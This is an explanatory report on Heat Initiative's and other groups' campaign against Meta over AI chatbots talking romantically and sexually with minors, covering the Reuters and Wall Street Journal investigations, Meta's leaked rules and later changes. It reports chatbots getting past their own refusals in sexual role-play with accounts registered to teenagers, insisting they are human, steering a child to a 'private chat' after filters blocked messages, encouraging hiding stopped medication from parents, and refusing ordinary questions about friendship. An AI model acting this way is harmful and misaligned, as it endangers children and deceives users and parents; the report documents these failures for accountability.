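# Heat Initiative's campaign against Meta over AI chatbots and minors

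## What did Meta's rules let its chatbots say to children?

On August 14, 2025, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed that Meta's written rules had allowed its AI chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The reporting won a Pulitzer Prize, and his article is reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. Senator Josh Hawley called for a congressional investigation the day the story was published, according to Axios' *Meta chatbot flirting with children requires investigation, senator says* (2025).

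In April, after The Wall Street Journal published its tests of Meta's chatbots in *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), the parents' organisation ParentsTogether Action warned families that Meta's assistant might groom users it took for children. Heat Initiative, a US group that campaigns against large technology companies, supported the warning, according to Meridian Magazine's *Parents Group Issues Urgent Warning*. In May, Heat Initiative also signed a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The children's advocacy group Fairplay led the letter and publicised it in *Over 80 Organizations Call on Meta to Stop Harming Kids*.

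Heat Initiative began in 2023 as a campaign against Apple. Its co-founder and chief executive, Sarah Gardner, had spent ten years at Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against online child sexual abuse, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sarah Gardner*. In an email that Apple (2023) answered on August 31, Gardner asked the company to detect, report and remove child abuse images from iCloud, its online storage service. Apple had proposed a similar scheme in 2021 but shelved it after protests from computer scientists and civil libertarians. Heat Initiative publicised its demand with a full-page newspaper advertisement and a banner flown over Apple's headquarters. The Intercept's *New Group Attacking iPhone Encryption Backed by U.S. Political Dark-Money Network* (2023) reported that the group had two employees and, citing The New York Times, $2 million from donors including the Oak Foundation.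 It also traced the group to its fiscal sponsor, the Hopewell Fund, which belongs to a Democratic-leaning network of non-profits with largely anonymous donors. The cryptographer Matthew Green objected to both the scanning and the anonymous money. The group's stated aim has since grown well beyond Apple. On its website, Heat Initiative now argues that technology "should be proven safe for children before it reaches them" and lists AI-enabled harms alongside child sexual exploitation.

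### Meta AI and AI characters

Meta AI is the company's general-purpose assistant. People reach it through the search bar in Meta's apps and can choose the voice it speaks in. AI characters run on the same technology, but each has a name, a personality and often a back story. Users make most of them, from a template or from scratch, with a Meta tool called AI Studio. In autumn 2023 Meta launched 28 of its own, many of them tied to athletes, rappers and influencers, and it deleted them within a year, except for a variant of one older-sister persona. Campaigners and legislators use a broader term, AI companion, for any chatbot designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant.

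Meta opened its generative AI products to users aged 13 and over. The Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg, after long lobbying by staff, approved barring accounts registered to teenagers from user-made characters. Technology site 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* found the block in force on Instagram around the time of the Journal's article. Meta AI stayed open to everyone aged 13 and over. Users supply their own birthdates, so a 12-year-old who enters an adult's birthdate has an adult's account.

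### The Wall Street Journal's tests

The Journal's reporters began testing in January 2025, after people familiar with the matter told them that Meta staff were worried. Over several months, they held hundreds of conversations with Meta AI and user-made characters, posing as users of different ages. Some of the test accounts were registered on Instagram as belonging to 13-year-olds. In some chats, the tester began by stating an age and school grade.

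Meta AI still engaged in sexual role-play with those accounts. It often refused at first or steered the conversation to something harmless, such as building a snowman, but testers could regularly get past the refusal by asking it to return to the earlier scene. It routinely made the user's age part of the story, including plans for avoiding the parents. It did the same in the voices of celebrities. Meta had paid them for the rights and, according to people familiar with the deals, had assured them that it would keep their voices out of sexual conversations. The reporters also found that the vast majority of the user-made characters Meta recommended as "popular" would enter sexual scenarios with adults. One of those characters was presented as a 12-year-old boy.

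Meta's own staff had found much the same. One employee wrote that in red-teaming, where testers try to make a system misbehave, the assistant would break its rules "within a few prompts" even after the tester claimed to be 13. Another objected to testing such capabilities on young people whose brains were still developing. Employees traced the problem to Meta's decision to make an exception for romantic role-play in its ban on explicit content. The decision followed a hacking conference in 2023, where Meta's chatbot had proved harder to provoke than its rivals but also duller, after which product managers told staff that Zuckerberg was upset at their caution. Safety staff warned that the exception would expose minors to sexual role-play and give adults access to sexualised characters posing as minors. They asked Meta to stop characters from impersonating minors and to block underage users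 from any bot capable of sexual role-play. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards.

Meta called the Journal's testing manipulative and unrepresentative of how most people use AI companions. Its spokesman said the scenario was so manufactured that it was "not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The first criticism has some merit, because reporters who press a chatbot for months learn what it can be made to do, but very little about how many teenagers try. But "hypothetical" goes too far, because Meta's own red-teamers had needed a few prompts, not the hours of manipulation the spokesman described.

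After seeing the findings, Meta built a separate version of Meta AI for accounts registered to teenagers, which would not go beyond kissing. Shortly before publication, the reporters found that Meta AI still often allowed romantic scenarios with a user who merely said they were underage.

### The Content Risk Standards

In August, after the Journal had shown how the chatbots behaved, Reuters obtained Meta's rules for them. "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's generative AI. The standards set a minimum, and stated that an acceptable reply was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist.

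Meta's rules had a section on users who describe themselves as children, eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children* reported. Its central rule allowed chatbots to engage a child in conversations that were "romantic or sensual". Chatbots were not allowed to describe sexual actions to a child during role-play, a limit that *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes alongside the central rule. Another passage allowed chatbots to comment on a child's attractiveness but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Among the sample replies showing what was allowed, some had the chatbot play a minor's romantic partner, including physical affection, and one admired the body of an eight-year-old.

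The standards limited how explicit a chatbot could be with minors but did not bar romantic roleplay with everyone under 18. The ban on describing a child as desirable, as Reuters quoted it, applied only to children under 13, so it excluded the teenagers Meta allowed on its apps. After Meta's change in April, the teenagers' version of Meta AI could still engage in romantic roleplay up to kissing, which is roughly what the standards permitted.

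The same standards also covered subjects other than children. They allowed a chatbot to give false medical information and to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta had not revised those passages when Reuters published its article. In a companion article, Horwitz described Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man who fell on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", the remaining Meta-made persona, and died. The chatbot had assured him that it was a real woman, which the standards did not restrict.

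### Meta's explanation

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the "examples and notes in question" were erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, that Meta had removed them, and that it should never have allowed such conversations. In a longer statement printed by Axios, Meta said its policies prohibit content that sexualises children, and distinguished those policies from "hundreds of examples, notes, and annotations" by teams working through hypothetical cases. A spokesperson told Semafor that the erroneous notes had been added to the underlying document (*Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*).

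The reported sign-off is hard to reconcile with Meta's claim of an error, because lawyers, policy staff, engineers and the chief ethicist do not usually approve rough notes. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, one of nine experts quoted in *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (Hendrix, 2025), took the approvals to mean that Meta had passed the standards at every level. The wording also counts against Meta. One sentence makes something acceptable and the next marks where it stops being acceptable, which suggests that whoever wrote the rule had thought about the boundary. Senator Edward Markey, in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, found the supposed error inexplicable and pointed out that the document repeatedly used children in its examples, although Meta claims to keep children off its platforms.

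In January 2026, a New Mexico court made public internal messages from the state's lawsuit against Meta. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), two employees wrote in March 2024 that colleagues were working on "Romance AI chatbots" for users under 18, and that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking and pointed to other messages in the filing, in which staff relayed Zuckerberg's view that explicit chatbots should be kept from younger users and that adults should not be able to create underage romantic partners. The filing contained nothing Zuckerberg had written himself, so its evidence of his role is secondhand. Even the position Stone described does not rule out chatbots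 that are romantic but not explicit with teenagers, which the standards allowed.

Part of Meta's account is still plausible. The people who approved the 200-page document may not have read every example, and the offending lines may not have been in the version they approved. If someone added those lines later, the approval is much weaker evidence that Meta endorsed them. The drafting history would show when they were added. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) demanded every draft, redline and final version, along with the names of those who approved the policies and how long the policies were in effect. Meta declined to give Reuters even the revised text. Based on what is public, "erroneous" could be a fair word for the replies about very young children, since they serve no product that Meta admits to offering. The word fits the general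 permission poorly, because that permission matches what staff were discussing in early 2024.

Stone also said that Meta barred its chatbots from such conversations with minors, but admitted that it had enforced the ban inconsistently. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows* carried the admission too. If the people training the chatbots worked from a text that called romantic talk with a child acceptable, a chatbot that produced such talk was within the standards they had been given, and the failing was in the rule rather than its enforcement.

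### Permission and frequency

The document is evidence of what Meta permitted, but it doesn't show how many children had a romantic exchange with a chatbot, or whether a trainer following the rule led to a particular reply. The Journal's tests show that the chatbots did produce such material for accounts registered to 13-year-olds while the rules still permitted it, but not how often. Staff told the Journal that companionship, often with romantic overtones, was the main way people used AI characters, and Clegg worried in his email that sexual interactions could become the main use among teenagers. Yet the Journal also reported that chatbots were not hugely popular among Meta's three billion users.

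A low count would be a better defence for a company that only hosts other people's posts. In Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025), Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, distinguished between allowing a user to post troubling content and producing it oneself. She was puzzled that Meta would let its bots generate some of the content its standards accepted, including the passage on race. She said the law had not yet settled what follows from this distinction, but "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question". Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, another of the experts whose views Hendrix collected, wanted lawmakers to make clear that Section 230, the US statute that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts, does not protect AI tools. In the conversations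 at issue here, Meta's system wrote the replies to children's prompts, and Meta's staff had set out in writing which replies were acceptable.

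## What did Heat Initiative and its allies demand?

Heat Initiative was already campaigning against Meta over social media in general when the Journal published its chatbot tests. On April 24, 2025, two days before the article, 45 bereaved families from the United States and Britain held a vigil outside Meta's office in Manhattan. Nicole Gill of the campaign group Accountable Tech, who marched with the families, credited the event to Heat Initiative, ParentsTogether Action and the youth-led coalition Design It For Us in *Grief into Action* (2025).

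The families delivered an open letter to Zuckerberg with more than 10,000 signatures. According to CBS News' *Protesters outside Meta's NYC office call for more protection for kids*, the signatories wanted Meta to stop promoting dangerous content to under-18s, remove adult accounts it knew to be a problem, and keep unknown adults from messaging children. WABC's *Grieving families hold vigil outside New York City Meta office* (2025) reported that parents also asked for an easier way to report harm. None of these demands concerned chatbots, and some of the deaths involved other companies' apps. One parent spoke of a son who had obtained fentanyl through Snapchat. Meta replied that Teen Accounts, the restricted Instagram accounts it launched in September 2024 for users under 18, already limited who could contact teenagers and what they saw. It added that 94% of parents found these protections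 helpful.

### The parent advisory

ParentsTogether Action included its own test of Meta AI in the warning it issued to parents on April 28. One of its researchers posed as a 14-year-old, stated her age and asked the assistant what to wear on a date with someone she had met online. The assistant approved of the plan. She then asked it to role-play the date, and it played a 24-year-old who offered her wine, turned romantic and approved of her lying to her parents. Screenshots in the group's *Parent Advisory* show that when she worried that her parents would object to the age difference, it replied that "age is just a number".

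Meta's complaint about manufactured tests also applies to this role-play, since the researcher supplied the scenario and asked for it, but not to the assistant's first answer. There, a self-described 14-year-old asked for practical advice about meeting a stranger, outside any role-play, and the assistant encouraged her. A single conversation is not enough to establish how often that would happen.

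Gardner, whose group had supported the advisory, told Meridian Magazine that Meta should never have released the original version of the chatbot "if it could do this to children". Shelby Knox, who directs online safety campaigns at ParentsTogether Action, called for regulators to act. In those comments, neither woman asked Meta to stop offering its chatbots to teenagers.

### The May 2025 coalition letter

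That demand came on May 7, in the letter to Zuckerberg that Fairplay led and more than 80 organisations signed. Fairplay opened a public petition the same day. Heat Initiative visibly contributed only by signing the letter, and none of the five supporters Fairplay quoted in its announcement were from the group.

The signatories wanted Meta to stop offering AI companions to anyone under 18 and to withdraw any companion that imitates a child or teenager. The second demand also covered adult users, because barring teenagers from companions would not have stopped adults from engaging in sexual role-play with bots posing as minors.

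It is less clear which products the demand about under-18s covered. The signatories described AI companions as conversing with users "through an anthropomorphized persona", which plainly fits AI characters but may or may not fit Meta AI. They probably meant both, since one of their main examples was a conversation between Meta AI and an account registered to a 13-year-old, and Fairplay's announcement referred simply to "AI chatbots". But Meta could read the letter narrowly and say it had complied by taking the characters away from teenagers while leaving them Meta AI. The signatories also didn't say how Meta should determine who is under 18, which matters when users supply their own birthdates.

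Fairplay (2025) and its co-signatories based their case for the ban partly on how companions work. Companions use text messages, generated "selfies" and live voice to build an emotional attachment that keeps people on the app. The signatories cited studies of adults who had become dependent on companions, along with press reports linking minors' use of them to serious harm and a death. They argued that children are less equipped than adults to cope, so they would be expected to fare worse. This inference is reasonable, but it is based on evidence from adults and a few individual cases.

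They also cited Meta's record, including the Journal's account of the staff warnings and allegations from a lawsuit Massachusetts filed in 2023. The state alleged that Meta's researchers had treated the immaturity of the teenage brain as an opportunity for growth, and that its leaders had kept plastic surgery filters for teenagers despite internal research on the harm to mental health. The groups concluded that "no set of promises" about safety, parental controls or guardrails would be enough.

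These two arguments support different remedies. If companions are inherently unfit for children, Meta's honesty hardly matters and every other company should withdraw its companions too. If the problem is that nobody can take Meta's word, outside testing might in principle substitute for trust, but the letter contained no test that Meta could pass. Common Sense Media, a signatory that reviews media and technology for families, had advised against AI companions for under-18s a week earlier. In Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded*, the psychiatrist Nina Vasan of Stanford Brainstorm said children should not use them "until there are stronger safeguards". The coalition letter included no such condition under which companions could return.

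The signatories told Zuckerberg that young users were "now paying the price". This went further than their evidence, because the Journal's tests used reporters posing as 13-year-olds. Their demand was also much broader than that of Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, who had written to Zuckerberg after the Journal's article. The coalition wanted companions removed regardless of how they behaved, while the senators wanted Meta to withdraw chatbots capable of sexual or romantic conversation with minors, a demand Meta could have met by changing how the chatbots behave.

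The unusually mixed signatories included the conservative Heritage Foundation, the progressive consumer group Public Citizen, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, Mental Health America, the AI policy group Encode AI and several foundations named after children who died. Civil libertarians had opposed Heat Initiative's campaign against Apple, but this demand did not involve scanning anyone's private files, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center signed it. The range of signatories made it hard for Meta to dismiss the demand as partisan. It adds less to the case for a ban, since they all relied on the same newspaper investigation and the same handful of studies.

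### Gardner's call for the new guidelines

On August 14, the day of the Reuters article, Gardner made a different demand, telling Rebecca Bellan of TechCrunch that Meta should publish its updated guidelines.

The coalition had asked for a ban, whereas Gardner was now asking for proof of a correction. Meta could meet either demand without meeting the other. It could withdraw companions from teenagers and keep its rules secret, or publish rules that still allowed a 13-year-old to have an AI companion. Heat Initiative could consistently want both, with disclosure as the minimum while the chatbots stayed available. Still, the demand for disclosure is in some tension with the May letter, because a published rulebook is a kind of promise and Heat Initiative had signed a statement that promises from Meta would not be enough.

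Publication would at least have shown how Meta defined "sexualized role play between adults and minors", which Stone said its policies prohibited. Belanger (2025) pointed out in *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* that outsiders could not tell without the new text. A chatbot playing a teenager's boyfriend, with nothing explicit, might or might not fit the definition.

Gardner's demand would have let parents check Meta's new rules, but not how the chatbots behaved in practice. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineer turned child-safety whistleblower, told Belanger that Meta should count how many children have bad experiences with its chatbots, whether or not they file a report. That count would have let parents check the results. He suggested adding a button beside the existing one for a "bad response". He said teenagers rarely use tools labelled "report", and one disturbed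 by a chatbot would struggle to find a category that fits.

### The Character.AI test

Heat Initiative's own evidence on chatbots came from a test of Character.AI, not a Meta product. Heat Initiative and ParentsTogether Action published the test in September 2025. Character.AI lets users create characters for others to talk to, and at the time it admitted children from the age of 13. Researchers working for ParentsTogether Action held the conversations, and Heat Initiative was their research partner.

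The researchers created accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15, using each child's age except for the 12-year-old, who had to register as 13. They picked ten bots likely to appeal to each child, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions, and talked to each bot for 15 minutes, stating the child's age within the first five. They then dropped the bots that gave perfunctory or repetitive answers and held longer conversations with the remaining 26.

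*Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a report by ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, recorded 669 harmful interactions in about 50 hours, or roughly one every five minutes. It classed 296 as grooming and sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation and addiction, 98 as violence or harm to self or others, 58 as mental health risks and 44 as racism and hate speech. A bot playing a Star Wars character advised a 13-year-old to stop taking her prescribed antidepressants and explained how to hide this from her parents. Other bots insisted that they were human. After the platform's filters blocked some sexual messages, one bot urged the child to move to a "private chat", although the conversation was already private.

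The researchers reached the figure of 669 by counting every reply with harmful content as one interaction, so a long role-play could add dozens to the total, and the total doesn't show how many of the 50 bots gave harmful replies. Their definition of harm was wide. Under grooming, it ran from simulated sexual activity to flirting and "excessive praise", and under emotional manipulation it included asking for more time together. The 15-minute conversations took up only 12.5 of the 50 hours, so about three-quarters of the time went to bots that the researchers had kept because they were lively. The total also combines conversations in which the researchers raised the sensitive topic with those in which the bot did. The rate of one harmful interaction every five minutes therefore applies to determined adult testers talking to selected bots, and an ordinary child's rate could be very different.

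The individual conversations are stronger evidence than the rate. ParentsTogether Action put the full transcripts online, so readers can judge the replies, and the advice about antidepressants is harmful under any definition. Character.AI told The Washington Post that users had made two of the celebrity bots in the test, imitations of Timothée Chalamet and Chappell Roan, and that it had removed them.

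ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative recommended limiting Character.AI to verified adults. They also asked policymakers to require all AI chatbots to check users' ages with more than a self-reported birthdate, which filled a gap in the May letter. They did not test Meta's bots, and wrote only that Character.AI was "likely not alone" in endangering children. Their test of Character.AI supports the coalition's argument that companions as a product are risky for minors, because it found similar failures at a company other than Meta. It can't show how Meta's chatbots behaved in September 2025, after Meta had changed its rules.

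### The Teen Accounts poll

In October 2025, Heat Initiative, ParentsTogether Action and Design It For Us published a poll of 800 Instagram users aged 13 to 15, taken that summer, when Teen Accounts were already in force. In the poll, 47% said they had come across unsafe content or unwanted messages in the past month. Over six months, the figure was nearly 60%, according to Alter (2025), in *Instagram Promised to Become Safer For Teens. Researchers Say It's Not Working*. Among those who had received unwanted messages, nearly 60% believed the senders were adults, and nearly 40% said a sender wanted a sexual or romantic relationship.

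The 47% combines different experiences, and the separate results are lower. Ruston (2026), in *Before You Trust Instagram's Teen Accounts, Take This Family Quiz*, reported that 23% of respondents had received unwanted messages or contact in the past month, 17% had encountered unwanted sexually suggestive content and 17% had encountered content about drugs or alcohol. Half said that Instagram had recommended accounts of strangers they believed were adults. Ruston described the sample of 800 as nationally representative. Random error alone would be about 3.5 percentage points either way.

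Meta spokesperson Liza Crenshaw told Alter that the poll was "deeply subjective" and reflected a misunderstanding of how the safety tools work. She said teenagers in Teen Accounts were seeing less sensitive content and receiving less unwanted contact. Without a comparable survey from before September 2024, the poll cannot show whether Teen Accounts helped, but it does show that many young teenagers still had the experiences that parents expected the accounts to prevent. "Subjective" is a weak objection to the figure for unwanted messages, since only the recipient can say whether a message was unwanted.

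A separate study, which Bejar helped design for other advocacy groups, tested the safety tools. Alter reported that of 47 features, eight worked as advertised, nine worked with limitations and 30 were ineffective or no longer available. Meta disputed that study too. The published results of Heat Initiative's poll cover posts, messages and recommended accounts, so they relate to whether Meta keeps its safety promises, and only indirectly to its chatbots.

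### From the "PG-13" update to 2026

Gardner told Alter on October 9 that parents should keep children off Teen Accounts unless they wanted them to have "an R-rated experience 24/7". Five days later Meta reached for the same comparison and announced that it would hold Teen Accounts to a "PG-13" standard, taken from American film ratings. The update also restricted Instagram's AI chatbots, according to Shibu (2025), in *Teen Accounts on Instagram Are Getting 'Significant' Updates to 'Prioritize Safety.'*

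Gardner doubted the update, and so did Josh Golin, Fairplay's executive director. Golin welcomed the adoption of one of his group's recommendations but saw "no reason to trust" that the changes would make Instagram safe (Fairplay, 2025). The label suggested an outside standard, but nobody outside Meta was applying one, which gave them some grounds for suspicion. Meta reworded its announcement in March 2026 after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, which runs the film ratings. Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025) now states that the association is neither rating Instagram's content nor endorsing its settings.

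When Meta let parents see the topics their teenagers raised with Meta AI, Golin objected in Fairplay's *Statement on Meta Allowing Parents to See Topics Their Teens Ask* (2026) that the chatbots' main function was still to foster unhealthy attachments that keep young people on the platform. Fairplay repeated the point in July 2026 in its *Statement on Meta AI Teen Self-Harm Alerts to Supervising Parents* (2026). Both statements follow the May letter's reasoning that better supervision cannot fix a product built to create attachment.

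Heat Initiative's work in 2026 extended beyond Meta's chatbots. The 2026 research featured on its website concerns Snapchat and Apple. In August 2026, its advocate Lennon Torres joined parents outside a federal courthouse in Oakland, California, as a trial of Meta opened. They held a banner with the names of nearly 600 children and young adults whose deaths they attributed to social media, according to The Korea Times' *Parents of social media victims see Meta trial as pivotal*.

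## What did Meta change, and did it meet the demands?

By October 2026, Meta had partly met the coalition's demand for a ban but had not met Gardner's demand that it publish its revised rules. In January 2026, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters, but it called the measure temporary and let them keep using Meta AI. Part of the revised rules became public through a leak.

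### The interim changes of August 2025

About two weeks after the Reuters article, Meta announced new training for its chatbots, which would no longer discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers or engage them in anything romantic or sexual. The chatbots would direct teenagers to professional help if those subjects came up. According to The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025), Meta also limited teenagers to AI characters focused on education and creativity, which ruled out personas such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl". As The Decoder described it, the training covered Meta's chatbots in general, including both Meta AI and the characters.

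Meta spokesperson Stephanie Otway called these "interim changes" and said more permanent ones would follow. She also admitted that the previous guidelines had been inadequate, which went further than Stone's earlier claim of an error.

The excluded personas cast some doubt on Meta's earlier protections. Users had almost certainly made "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", since Meta had deleted nearly all the characters it made itself. Meta was supposed to have barred teenagers' accounts from user-made characters by April, so either that block had gaps or teenagers could reach such characters through an app it did not cover.

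The interim changes came close to what Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal had asked for in the spring but fell well short of the ban the coalition had demanded, because teenagers could still use some of the characters.

### Common Sense Media's tests

Common Sense Media (2025) published a risk assessment of Meta AI on August 28, just before news of the interim changes. It covered the assistant and its companion-like forms, both in the standalone app and within Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. When prompted, the chatbot helped plan a joint suicide, illegal drug use and the cyberbullying of other students. It missed clear signs of self-harm, yet refused legitimate questions about friendship and growing up. Companions claimed to have seen teenagers "in the hallway". Meta AI also stored details such as extreme weight-loss goals and brought them up again in conversation.

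Common Sense Media listed these failures in its announcement without saying how many conversations its testers held or how often each failure occurred, so the list is weak evidence of what a typical teenager would encounter. The testing also came before Meta announced the new training, so only repeating the same tests could show whether the training worked.

The group, which had signed the May letter, concluded that nobody under 18 should use Meta AI. The letter had left open whether the ban should cover this general assistant as well as the characters. The group's founder, James Steyer, said that no teenager should use Meta AI "until its fundamental safety failures are addressed", which he thought would require rebuilding the system completely.

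### The leaked guidelines

In autumn 2025, Business Insider obtained revised guidelines that Meta's contractors were using to train and test its chatbots. According to Fox News' summary, the guidelines allowed a chatbot to discuss child exploitation for academic or preventive purposes, explain in general terms how grooming works, and give minors non-sexual advice about social difficulties. They barred it from describing or endorsing sexual relationships between children and adults, telling anyone how to find child sexual abuse material, taking part in role-play that portrayed a character under 18, or sexualising children under 13. *Meta Tightens Chatbot Rules After Leak Shows Stricter Child-Safety Bans*, from Particle.news, also lists romantic role-play involving minors as banned.

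These rules revoked the permission that had caused the scandal. They also partly met the coalition's second demand, that Meta withdraw companions that imitate a child or teenager, because the ban on chatbots playing anyone under 18 applies to users of all ages.

The ban on sexualised descriptions looks much as it did before. In both accounts of the leak it stops at 13, as the corresponding ban did in the Content Risk Standards. The role-play rules bar a chatbot from acting as a 14-year-old's boyfriend, but the reports leave unclear whether a chatbot could comment on her body in an ordinary conversation. Stone told Business Insider that Meta prohibits sexualised or romantic role-play involving minors and has additional guardrails, which may close this gap.

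Anyone could check that if Meta published the full text, as Gardner had asked, but it does not appear to have done so. Meta missed Senator Hawley's first deadline for documents and had begun to give them to him by the time Fox News reported on the leak, but this did not make the rules available to parents. A leak is not much of a substitute for publication either, because Meta can revise its guidelines the next day without anyone outside the company knowing.

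### The parental controls of October 2025

In September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into how chatbots from Meta and five other companies affect children and teenagers. Meta made its next announcement on October 17 (ETCentric, *Meta Bolsters Parental Controls for AI in Wake of FTC Inquiry*). In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, set out controls that would let parents turn off their teenagers' one-on-one chats with AI characters.

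Parents who did not want to turn off every character could block particular ones. Parents would also get "insights" into the topics their teenagers discussed with characters and with Meta AI, but no access to the conversations. Meta would start releasing the controls early in 2026. Ortutay (2025) reported in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions* that parents would be unable to turn off Meta AI, though the new "PG-13" limits would apply to AI chats.

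For Meta this was a change of course, if the messages in the New Mexico lawsuit about Zuckerberg's rejection of parental controls are accurate.

The coalition had already rejected this kind of remedy. Under Meta's plan, a teenager would keep access to the characters unless a parent intervened. Golin had described the "PG-13" announcement as Meta's attempt to forestall legislation and reassure worried parents. Those motives would fit the October 17 announcement equally well, but they are little evidence of whether the controls would work.

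### The suspension of AI characters

Meta had still not released the controls on January 23, 2026, when it announced that it was "temporarily pausing teens' access to existing AI characters globally". The pause would start within weeks and last until an updated version with parental controls was ready, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026). It applied to users who had given a teenager's birthdate and to users who said they were adults but who were probably teenagers according to Meta's age-prediction technology. Both groups could still use Meta AI.

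The suspension was the closest Meta came to the ban the coalition wanted. It applied worldwide, required no action from parents, and covered at least some children who had lied about their age. How many it caught depends on how well the age prediction works. The suspension was meant to be temporary, but as of October 2026 Meta does not appear to have brought the characters back for teenagers.

Meta's change still fell short of the demand in two ways. Meta was preparing a new version of the characters for teenagers, whereas the coalition wanted minors to have no companions at all, and minors could still use Meta AI. On the narrow reading of the May letter, Meta had complied for the time being. On the broader reading, which Common Sense Media's recommendation supports, Meta had met perhaps half of the demand.

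The timing makes it hard to credit campaigners with the decision. AJC, an Atlanta newspaper, pointed out that Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles the following week over its apps' harm to children. A second trial, in New Mexico, opened on February 2, ten days after the announcement, and Engadget noted that Meta's lawyers had been trying to keep testimony about chatbots out of it. With two jury trials approaching, Meta had an obvious reason to remove a product that made it look careless with children, even without pressure from campaigners. Character.AI had also barred teenagers from its chatbots the previous autumn, so Meta risked looking worse than a smaller competitor.

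The trials don't settle the question either. In August Meta had promised permanent measures, and in October it had promised new controls for early 2026, so some announcement was due around January anyway. Meta said it wanted to finish the updated version first. Internal messages from January could show which of these reasons mattered, as the messages from 2024 did for earlier decisions.

### The New Mexico case

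New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, well before the Journal tested its chatbots. Most of the case concerned social media, but it also produced some of the best evidence of how Meta handled AI. Besides the messages about Zuckerberg, the state presented results from Meta's own testing. Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, testified, based on internal documents, that the chatbots violated Meta's content policies almost two-thirds of the time. In tests involving the sexual exploitation of minors, they failed nearly 70% of the time, according to *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*, a news report on the trial.

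These rates matter more as evidence that Meta knew its chatbots often failed than as a measure of the share of teenagers' conversations that went wrong. Testers usually choose prompts that are likely to cause a failure, and the public can't learn much from the rates without knowing which version of the chatbots Meta tested.

After a jury trial in February and March and a second trial before a judge in May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on August 6 that Meta had created a public nuisance. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he based his reasoning about chatbots on an inconsistency in Meta's defence. Meta had spent much of the proceedings explaining how often adolescents get around its safety tools, yet it professed "exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as instructed. Biedscheid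 held that mischievous or malicious use was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". This answers Meta's complaint that the Journal's scenarios were hypothetical, at least as far as what the company should have planned for.

He ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised interactions between its chatbots and New Mexico users under 18. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor, which addresses the coalition's worry about adults and bots posing as minors. The word "prevent" makes the order stricter than Meta's own rules, since a written policy would not be enough if the chatbots kept breaking it. But Meta could still offer AI companions to every teenager in New Mexico, as long as the chatbots complied with the order.

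The order has several weak points:

- **Age.** Biedscheid concluded that federal privacy law prevented him from making Meta collect personal data from children to check their ages. He adopted measures that Meta had proposed, which he called "far from ideal or sufficient". Under them, Meta must treat a user it believes to be under 18 as a minor until the user proves otherwise.
- **WhatsApp.** His orders apply to Facebook and Instagram but exclude WhatsApp, because it does not recommend people or content to teenagers. That reasoning has little to do with chatbots, and people can use Meta AI in WhatsApp too. The position of the separate Meta AI app is unclear.
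- **Time and place.** The obligations last five years and apply only in New Mexico. Meta said it would appeal, PBS reported, and the five-year clock stops during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

Biedscheid refused the state's request for an independent monitor. Instead, Meta must report to the court on its compliance every June and December. If the order stands, those reports could come closer to the proof of correction Gardner asked for than anything Meta has volunteered, although the company would be reporting on itself.

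Later that month, Meta settled a separate case with 52 attorneys general. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes terms on matters such as late-night use and notifications, but none specific to chatbots. One term could still affect chatbots indirectly. It requires Meta to be able, within a year, to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a specified degree of accuracy, and every restriction Meta places on teenagers' use of AI depends on that ability.

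### Parental supervision of Meta AI

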